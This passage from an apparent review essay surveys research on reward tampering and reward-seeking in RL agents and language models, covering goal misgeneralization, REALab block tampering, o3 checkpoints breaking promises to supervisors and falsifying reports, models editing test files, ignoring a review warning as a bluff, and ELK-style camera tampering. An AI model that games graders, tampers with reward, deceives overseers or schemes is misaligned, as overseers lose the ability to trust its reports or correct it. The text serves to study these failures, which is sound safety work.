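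Other games gave similar results. A mouse trained in a maze with cheese always in the top-right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It also relied on the corner when training placed the cheese at different spots in a small region around the corner, and stopped only when that region became quite large. In the stagewise study by Elliott and colleagues, the mouse learned to head for the usual corner before it learned to go straight to the cheese.

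In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed its inventory in a corner of the screen.

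These agents had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic is the closest thing such an agent has to a reward hypothesis. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were high at the end of the level, and seeing a coin didn't discernibly change them. Langosco's team then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to go right, so there is no single answer to what this agent takes its reward to be about.

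### Color, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seems to have preferred color over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze to find out why. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. One that uses only the green grid can't see a red line on a black background, but it can see a yellow gem.

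They trained 100 agents that differed only in the *random seed*, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it sees. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. In a version with black backgrounds, new agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. How strongly an agent preferred green to red explained 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for color therefore came from which color channel of the image an agent happened to rely on.

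The random seed can also produce rare behavior. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A handful of runs can easily miss such a case. The study also shows that researchers can describe an agent's goal in the wrong terms. Many of the networks recognized their target in a way that didn't fit the choice between color and shape, though that was a natural way to describe it.

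### Inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco's maze-solving agents. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. They then tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner.

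Always guessing "cheese" predicted the mouse's choice 71.4% of the time, while a formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the team accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby draws the mouse toward it. This fits an agent with several drives that depend on the situation, as Turner describes, better than an agent with one goal.

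About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16 numbers. Eleven of these channels appeared to track the cheese's location. To check, the team replaced their values with values from other mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the choice point in 11% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was somewhere else, the swap changed that move in 40%. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

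Editing the channels gave only partial control over the agent. The agent was harder to steer toward targets far from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Still, this is direct evidence that a trained policy can represent an external object and use that representation to choose its actions. Researchers could use the same methods to look for a representation of the reward device in an agent that can observe such a device.

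### Training on levels that separate the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple explanation of why a few informative levels may not be enough. If a policy pursues the wrong goal but fails only in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels, and the most it can lose in a level is 1, its average loss is at most $\alpha$. When the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score can therefore produce that mouse.

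The team recommends training for *minimax expected regret* instead:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\Lambda$ is a mixture of levels chosen by an adversary, and $G$ is the policy's expected regret on that mixture. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks the levels where doing so causes the most regret. The team proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on this objective also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels.

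In experiments in two environments, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended one. In a third environment, the threshold was about 1%. The adversarial methods usually needed fewer such levels. The strongest method, which could edit levels and knew the best possible score for each, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But in the game with keys and chests, a version that had to estimate the best possible score did worse than ordinary training.

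Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the levels that separate the goals. If it isn't, the method could encourage tampering. Suppose some levels let the agent cover its camera with a high number. If the adversary calculates regret from the number that reaches the algorithm, an agent that leaves the camera alone has high regret there. The adversary would then select more of these levels, and training would teach the agent to cover the camera. To avoid this, the designers would need a separate measure of task performance that the agent can't alter.

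### The agents could not see their reward

The networks in Langosco's experiments received pixels and had no memory. The reward went to the training algorithm, not to the policy, and the agent could get it only by reaching the coin or the cheese. An agent pursuing coins and an agent pursuing reward would both have gone to the coin, wherever it was. The results therefore show which feature of the environment the agent learned to pursue, such as the coin's usual position rather than the coin itself, but they don't show whether agents learn to pursue such features rather than the reward signal.

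This supports Cohen's suspicion that some of these agents couldn't have corrected themselves because they no longer saw their reward. However, Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose inputs included its past reward. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed every episode, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner anyway, although the reward it saw was increasingly negative. It scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

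That agent clearly wasn't using its reward to check what its task was, but this is weak evidence that agents in general prefer goals about the world. The partner was always right in training, so the agent had little reason to check its reward while following the partner. The recurrent network in the earlier lever example does use its past rewards, because it has no other way to tell which lever gives reward. So agents may need training in which the reward is informative as well as visible before they learn to track it.

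### A bucket over the agent's head

Some researchers have built environments in which the agent can affect its own reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small grid environment where an agent waters tomatoes by walking onto them. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One square holds a bucket, which goes over the agent's head and makes every tomato look watered. A separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

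Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to use the bucket. They earned high reward but did badly on the hidden score. Using the bucket resembles putting paper in front of the magic box's camera.

The result doesn't show that these agents wanted the signal. An agent that wanted watered tomatoes and trusted its observations would also have stayed on the bucket square. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that the square isn't a clever way to water the tomatoes, such as a sprinkler. Also, the bucket was available throughout training and gave high reward, so the agents' reward histories did not fit both explanations equally. Training could make agents favor the square even if they had no hypothesis about why it gave high reward.

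Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these environments to language models that had not trained on them. The prompts described the possible actions but not the goal or the reward. In the tomato environment, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, which is consistent with using the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.01 on both. The maximum visible reward was about 55, so GPT-5-mini was far from spending all its time in the bucket, and it may have stepped in while exploring.

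High safety scores can also be misleading. In an environment that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, another model scored well because it wrongly treated the shutdown square as something to collect. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, in environments other than the tomato one, and found that the gap between visible and hidden reward grew.

### Reward stored in movable blocks

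In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a three-dimensional world with no separate reward channel. Two blocks on the floor store the reward as the difference between their positions along one axis. The simulation writes a new reward by moving one block, and the agent receives the resulting number along with its view of the room. But the agent can also push the blocks or pick them up.

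The task was to collect apples. Small ones were worth 1, and a large one worth 10 was in a room that the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. Moving a block changed the reward without making any apple look collected, so this tampering was easier to distinguish from the task than the use of the bucket. The team compared three kinds of agent:

| What the blocks told the agent | What the agent did |
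|---|---|
| Its reward at each step | Went straight to the blocks and carried them away, ignoring the apples |
| The action a demonstrator would take | Collected apples and left the blocks alone |
| How good an action would be in the long run | Collected apples, but picked up a block whenever it came close to one |

The third agent chose each action only for its immediate effect on the number it received. It had no reason to cross the room to reach a block, but it would pick up one beside it. Looking only one step ahead therefore made tampering depend on the agent's distance from a block but did not prevent it.

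A companion paper by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, explains why the first agent tampered. A standard algorithm treats whatever number arrives as the reward, so it strengthens actions that raise the number by corrupting it. (Their proposed remedy, decoupled approval, trains the agent on feedback about an action chosen separately from the one it takes.)

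Turner can accept this result, since he grants that early contact with a reward button can make an agent want to press it. The blocks were within reach throughout training, and moving them changed the reward by much more than an apple did. The agent may also have come to value carrying blocks, as Byrnes's imaginary AI comes to value pressing the button on the wall. REALab shows that training can produce reliable tampering, but it doesn't show whether an agent that had earned reward only from apples would tamper when it first got the chance.

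Kumar and colleagues can measure how much the number the agent reads differs from the number the simulation wrote, but they have no principled way to tell whether an agent actively tampered with the device or merely failed to keep it working. They therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

### The button test

A reader of *Reward is not the optimization target* proposed a test in which tampering is possible but barely worthwhile. An agent does a simple task close to where it starts. Later, in another part of the grid, an automated system sets a row of buttons, and their pattern at the end of the episode determines the reward. If the agent leaves the buttons alone, the reward correctly reflects whether it did the task in 99% of episodes and is random in the rest. The agent can walk over and change the buttons, but the rule linking patterns to rewards is slightly complicated,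 so the agent won't learn it immediately.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and half of all button patterns give 1. An agent that always does the task and leaves the buttons alone earns 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.995 on average. If it knew the rule and always set the buttons correctly, it would earn 1. If it changed them at random, it would earn 0.5. Knowing the rule would thus raise its average reward by 0.005, while changing the buttons at random would lower it by 0.495, or 99 times as much.

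The reader made different predictions for three kinds of agent:

- An agent trained by plain gradient descent, as in policy gradient methods, almost certainly learns the task and never learns to use the buttons if random presses are very costly. If random presses do little harm, a sizeable fraction of such agents learn to press the buttons instead of doing the task.
- A sizeable fraction of model-based agents, such as the game-playing program EfficientZero, learn to use the buttons even when random presses are very costly. The fraction may depend on how well the agent has learned the task and how different the two courses of action are.
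- An agent built to explore and solve hard problems, such as DeepMind's Agent57, is much more successful at learning the rule and collecting the extra reward.

The arithmetic helps explain the difference between the first two. A policy gradient method strengthens a habit only if it increases reward at the agent's current skill level, so training tends to remove clumsy presses before they become skillful. A model-based agent sees a pattern and a reward at the end of every episode. It can work out the rule from these observations, then use its model to find the right presses without losing much reward to mistakes.

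Turner replied that he would make roughly the same predictions, so the proposed test wouldn't settle much between him and the reader. They disagreed more about capable agents. Turner still thought that an agent that didn't press the button early in training won't want it later, while the reader expects Agent57 or its successors to press it once they work out how. The reader thinks the changes that help agents solve hard exploration games also make them act as if they were motivated by reward. A version of the test with the buttons behind a door that opens only late in training would test their disagreement more directly.

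Recent work suggests that the training method may not be enough to predict what an agent learns. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained model-free agents with memory to find food and water while avoiding predators. They could accurately predict an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal state. Training had required the agent to track its current position, but not to plan or learn a model of the world.

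Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider this a strong sign of implicit planning. It is weaker evidence that the agent compares the outcomes of different plans, because an agent following fixed habits could also take a predictable route. If these agents do plan, a model-free agent with memory might foresee what the buttons would do, and the reader's first prediction could be wrong.

### What a decisive experiment would need

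None of these experiments combines the conditions needed to test which reward hypothesis an agent prefers.

| Experiment | Could the agent observe its reward? | Could it change its reward without doing the task? | Could it do so during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun and the mazes | No | No | No |
| Colored spheres | Yes | No | No |
| Tomatoes | Indirectly, from how they looked | Yes | Yes |
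| REALab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A decisive experiment | Yes | Yes, in the test | No |

The reward channel would have to work perfectly during training, with the reward device in view but out of reach. Otherwise the agent's rewards would already favor one hypothesis. The task should also change often, for instance by tying reward to a different object in each episode, so that the agent has to use its past rewards to work out what to do. If it never learned to do that, leaving the device alone would be weak evidence about its preferences.

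The agent would also need to understand how the device works without ever having been rewarded for tampering. Researchers could let it practice moving similar blocks that aren't connected to its reward, then use methods like those of Mini and colleagues to check whether the network represents the blocks that are connected and what they do.

In the test, researchers would freeze the agent's weights and let it choose between moving the blocks for a high reward and doing the task for no reward, similar to the choice suggested for the trash robot. Tampering must leave the task visibly undone, or the experiment would have the same problem as the bucket example.

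The agent's second choice may be as informative as its first. If the researchers move the blocks themselves, the agent receives a high reward while the task is undone. An agent that did the task only because it believed reward came from it should then start moving the blocks, while one that values the task for its own sake should carry on as before. Because the weights are frozen, any change in behavior must come from the agent's memory of what it has just seen.

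Researchers would need to train many agents, given how much the random seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in one agent in 500, they would need about 1,500 agents. Each agent took 40 minutes of GPU time in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, so training 1,500 would take about 1,000 hours. Researchers would also need a baseline for how often agents step on objects by accident, since a mouse heading for one object in that maze accidentally stepped on another about 20% of the time.

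Even a clear result would apply only to the kind of agent tested. Researchers could check Byrnes's account by repeating the experiment with a hidden device, or with an agent that learns about the device before it learns the task.

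## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement

A game-playing agent has to learn what its reward device is before anyone can test whether it wants the reward. A language model has already read about graders, scores and training runs when reinforcement learning begins, so researchers can skip that step. They can let the model edit its own reward function, or change its beliefs about what earns reward and see whether its behavior changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had access to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

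### Letting a model edit its reward function

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to nudge Claude, step by step, into modifying its own reward function. Turner cites the experiment in support of his forecast and counts 8 modifications in about 33,000 trials, even though the function was clearly broken.

This suggests that Claude in 2024 had little drive to raise its score directly. But as Turner acknowledges, a model can also choose answers because they score well, without tampering with the scoring, and the experiment didn't test for that. The result is also old, and the model was much weaker than today's.

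Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that rewarding cheating during training makes models misbehave on prompts unlike those they trained on. They suggest that these models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

*Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers gave some of the same tests to o3 checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) and found no misaligned behavior. The two findings are compatible, because successful cheating was very rare in that part of o3's training.

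### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. To tell this apart from good intentions, the team made models believe that the grader and some other authority wanted opposite things:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style of code and the other authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
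2. A language model turned the description of each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and counted how often each style appeared.

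If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the other authority and $f$ the style, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often style $f$ appears when the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers its opposite. The second is how often it appears when those preferences are reversed. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap, and one that used comprehensions at the same rate regardless of either preference would have a gap of zero.

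The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so a model can't produce a gap just by imitating the AIs it has read about. The team put the beliefs in documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or treat it as a test.

An earlier version of the method, in which the documents gave only one authority's preference, didn't work. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional European regulation that favored comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users could follow the grader because it assumes that users share the grader's preference. Documents in which the grader's and users' preferences conflict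 block this inference.

### Checks on models with known targets

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models whose targets they had chosen, because nobody knows in advance whom a real model is trying to please. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps favored the target each model was trained to please. For example, when the style tested was comprehensions, the model trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap in favor of the grader over users.

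On three other coding tests, the user-pleasing model sided slightly with the grader on average. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and training moved it toward users on every test, but not far enough to reverse the lean on these three. The method therefore detected the direction of the change even where it misidentified which side the model favored, so comparisons between versions of a model are more trustworthy than the size or sign of any single gap.

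The training for these checks was light, and the team acknowledges that it may have taught the models surface habits. Even if the method works on these models, it may not detect a goal a model acquired over a long reinforcement run.

### Fourteen coding tests during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from a part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They used three style choices (comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and two ways of handling errors) and four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European law). They fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of the three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions per pair.

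They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks and averaged the gaps, measured in log odds. The table gives their calculated probability that the average gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Pair of authorities | Probability that the gap grew |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 |
| Grader and European law | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 |
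| Users and European law | 0.980 |
| OpenAI's leadership and European law | 0.835 |

The probabilities don't measure how much the gaps grew. The gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, although the one between users and European law probably increased. The gaps between the grader and the other three authorities grew much more on average, but unevenly. On short Python problems, all three of these gaps very probably increased. On coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

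All of this evidence comes from a single training run. The Olmo 3 study mentioned earlier found no such increase, so the o3 trend may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

### A promise to a supervisor

The team also tested whether the model's beliefs about the grader affect its honesty, which, unlike its use of quotation marks, has moral significance. In one test, the model needs a certain tool to finish a coding task, but to get the necessary permissions, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It must then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

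One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Højmark and colleagues report how often each broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

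The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any of the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted tasks finished changed little. The belief that the grader wanted honesty made the model mostly honest. According to those documents, the leadership wanted the task finished, so the model was again siding with the grader against its developers when it kept its promise. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The team suspects that reading so much about honesty had this effect, whichever authority favored it.

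In a second test, the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

### Other explanations for the trend

The pairs without the grader are meant to test whether later checkpoints simply respond more to any authority they read about. This control can miss such a change if the model has no preference between the authorities in those pairs. Suppose a model recalls the documents in only some of its tasks, and always follows the grader when it does. If it recalls them in 10% of tasks early in training and 40% later, the grader gap grows from 10 points to 40, though the model's preferences are the same. If it has no preference between users and European law, the gap for that pair stays at zero however often it recalls the documents.

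On the ten tests that Højmark and colleagues added to their original four, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents in about 11% of its longest reasoning traces, up from about 1% at the early checkpoint. They accept that this explains part of the trend. To see whether it explains all of it, they repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference. The grader gaps still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair. However, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten added tests, so the comparison depends on a small and unusual sample.

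When the models mentioned the documents, they almost always brought up the grader and rarely the other authorities. Reinforcement may make thoughts about the grader more frequent, since a policy gradient update strengthens features that are active when a program scores well. If so, part of what looks like better recall is an early stage of reward-seeking.

A model might also follow the grader because it considers the grader a good judge of code. In one of the documents, graders treat comprehensions as a sign of Python expertise. A model whose only goal was good code could reasonably trust that judgment over an executive's opinion about loops. But the team tried to describe all the authorities in equally favorable terms, and this explanation fits the broken promises less well, since breaking a promise doesn't make the code better.

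Graders may also be more closely associated with programming than executives are. A test against Python's official style guide would help settle this, but the team hasn't run one.

### Models that had learned to cheat

If the method measures reward-seeking, models that have learned to cheat for reward should have larger gaps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two such models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Training had rewarded both models for any program that passed its tests, and both had learned to edit the test files.

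Højmark and colleagues report that the average grader gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version. These figures are for comprehensions on the short Python problems, averaged over the grader's three rivals. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, and its gap between the grader and users, for instance, rose from 0 to 7 points. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply.

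The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of editing them can't explain why the models changed their coding style. This complicates Turner's distinction between specification gaming and reward optimization, because training that rewards specification gaming may make a model optimize more for its grader in general. If so, evidence that a model only games its specifications is less reassuring about the effects of further training.

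### What written reasoning can't settle

Reading what a model writes before it answers seems a simpler way to learn its motives. Both o3 checkpoints sometimes wrote openly about satisfying a grader. But Turner gives four readings of a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X":

- The model is using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
- It is repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AIs reason about reward.
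- It wants reward as a means to something else.
- It values reward for its own sake.

Only the last is what his 2022 essay argued against, and the sentence would look the same in all four cases.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the same part of o3's training and found that the model increasingly engaged in what they call *metagaming*, or reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. It began to guess at hidden tests and how the scoring program might be written, and it used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. In one test, where the model fills out a survey and then reports its answers to a safety board, metagaming increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

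The absence of such reasoning is also hard to interpret. In the test about falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

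Even an explicit offer of reward is hard to interpret. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which a direct instruction conflicts with a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model. It did so even when the hint was in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. When the prompt warned that humans would review its reasoning if it used the hint, the late checkpoint sometimes decided the warning was a bluff and used the hint anyway.

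Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the authorities' preferences in the prompt. This method correctly identified a target the team had given a model in its instructions, and both o3 checkpoints leaned toward the grader. But the method didn't show the expected growth in this lean during training, and in several conditions the early checkpoint had the larger gap. For a newer model, GPT-5.5, adding one line to the prompt changed gaps of 19 and 40 points toward the grader into small gaps in the other direction.

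The researchers think the prompt experiments gave flat results because later models recognize the stated conflict as a test and try to work out what the tester wants. That is plausible, and in a few transcripts a model called the conflict a possible trap and then answered against the grader. But the researchers expected reward-seeking to grow, and they trust the fine-tuning method, which showed growth, over the prompt experiments. They concede that the prompt results could be flat whether or not reward-seeking grew. The evidence for an upward trend therefore depends mainly on the fine-tuning method.

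### Signs of the grader inside the network

Anthropic has searched its models' internal activity for thoughts about graders that the models may not write down. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a report published with the model in May 2026), it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

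The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers identified activity associated with awareness of a grader and suppressed it while the model worked on coding tasks. The model then earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits that graders encourage. As with the edits to the maze-solving network, changing an internal representation changed what the model did.

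The effects were modest, though. According to details of the card quoted by a reader of the post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, most of the affected habits concerned style and presentation, and suppressing the activity caused no serious increase in misaligned behavior. The activity was weaker in ordinary use than in training. Making the training tasks look more like ordinary use also changed some of the habits but reduced grader awareness modestly at most, so that awareness can't be their only cause.

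In their summary for OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark's team classifies Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model can know that it will be graded without caring only about the grade. Still, the experiment with suppressed activity shows that this awareness affects behavior.

### Which part of the reward channel

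A model that writes code might pursue what its developers want, a favorable judgment from the grader, or a high score stored by the training software. The late o3 checkpoint often put what it thought the grader wanted ahead of what the developers wanted, which counts against the idea that it simply pursued its developers' intentions. But the documents never described a case where the grader's judgment and the stored score differed.

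The results therefore support the view that the models' goals concern something in the middle of the channel between the world and the reward signal. A model with such a goal might exploit a careless grader or deceive it, yet have no reason to overwrite the memory cell that holds its score. None of the models in these tests tried to change a stored reward, so they don't meet Turner's criteria for a reward optimizer.

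Researchers could use the same method to separate the grader's judgment from the recorded score, a later step in the reward channel. Suppose one set of documents described a grader that approves of double quotes and a software fault that records higher scores for single quotes. A model that aims for the grader's approval should use double quotes, while one that aims for a high recorded score should use single quotes. Swapping the styles in a second set would let researchers compare the effects of the judgment and the score, as the original experiment did for the grader and the developer. The documents would have to make clear that the fault was permanent, or a model might predict that someone would correct the scores.

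This extension would still not show why a model seeks approval. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or, like a schemer, for some other purpose. These two kinds of model could behave very differently once the grader has no power over them.

Readers of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argued over whether the late o3 checkpoint wanted reward for its own sake or was a schemer, seeking reward to serve some other aim. One reader thought it was probably close to wanting reward for its own sake, because a schemer would avoid exposing itself by taking such an obvious hint. A co-author replied that training had not yet punished the model for looking misaligned, so a schemer would have had little reason to hide. A schemer could also have come to seek reward out of habit, without thinking about its deeper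 aim in most tasks. Honestly offering a model reward for bad behavior might normally distinguish the two, but the co-author said that this checkpoint responds to nearly any such offer by speculating at length about what the tester really wants, and its answer then fits almost any interpretation.

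## Whether designers can tilt agents toward the world-state reading

Designers who want an agent to take its reward to be about the world can give it different evidence, a different prior or a different kind of feedback. If the agent is a language model, they can also change what it learns before reinforcement learning begins.

### Marking some rewards as false

One of the hosts of Hear This Idea proposed putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers need some way to tell the agent this. Suppose they press a button whenever a reward is false, and the agent's computer registers the press. If the box displays 0.4 but the paper shows 0.9, the designers press the button and the agent gets no reward for that step.

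The world-state hypothesis doesn't change. The signal hypothesis becomes "reward equals the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the record again. It can include any prediction for the moments when someone presses the button, such as a reward of zero, because the agent never sees a reward then.

The exception makes the signal hypothesis longer, but perhaps not by much, since an agent that understands cameras can also represent a button. The table shows the effect on the general agent from the earlier example, whose signal hypothesis began five bits longer than its rival, assuming that each exception takes 10 bits and that the test still reduces the agent's reward by one unit.

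| Exceptions in the signal hypothesis | Extra bits | Probability | Expected gain from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3% | 3,000 |
| One | 15 | 0.003% | 3 |
| Two | 25 | 0.000003% | 0.003 |

The test is still worth running if there is one exception, but not if there are two. Cohen grants that designers might keep adding such complications until the agent no longer considered the signal hypothesis, and would like someone to investigate whether that is reasonable.

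Designers face two obstacles. First, the hypothesis's length depends on how many different exceptions it needs, so pressing one button a thousand times adds no more length than pressing it once. Second, even if designers use ten unrelated markers, such as a button, a flag and a spoken word, an agent that works with people could cover them all with the single exception "unless the designers object".

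The other obstacle is that some signal hypotheses need no exception for the marked cases. "Reward equals the number that reaches the algorithm" already fits those cases, because no number reaches the algorithm. Designers could instead send the correct reward, so that the agent receives 0.4 while the paper shows 0.9. That would refute the hypothesis about the camera, but the hypothesis about the algorithm's input would still predict the reward perfectly, because the correction also has to reach the algorithm.

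If an agent believes that the camera determines its reward unless someone presses the button, it also has a reason to keep people away from the button.

### Reporters that tell people what they would have believed

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a closely related problem in a system that answers questions. In their thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences make the video look good by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

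The network must in some sense represent the tampering to predict a false picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the network's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. They might let a weak AI run the vault and include some attempts at tampering that any viewer would notice. Two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly:

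- The *direct translator* converts the network's own picture of the vault into human terms. If the network tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when a stronger AI tampers in a way that people can't detect, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Adding examples of obvious tampering doesn't help, because people would notice it and the human simulator would also answer correctly. If people ever label an example wrongly, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistake.

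Cohen's designers know how the piece of paper in front of the camera affects the reward, so they can mark those cases. But Christiano and colleagues consider tampering that can't be marked because nobody can recognize it. They don't think adding cameras is enough, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat every camera.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a strategy that doesn't require people to label undetectable tampering. It considers two situations that look identical on video, one with a safe diamond and one with a stolen diamond and a hacked camera. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, must give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is happening in the room. But a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to some other hidden fact, such as the voltage on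 a wire, without answering the question about the diamond.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the problem into a test for real language models. Each example in their four datasets includes several measurements of whether an event happened. The measurements are always right in a trusted set, but in an untrusted set they sometimes all indicate that the event happened when it didn't. The task is to distinguish these false positives from true ones without access to the true answers for the untrusted set.

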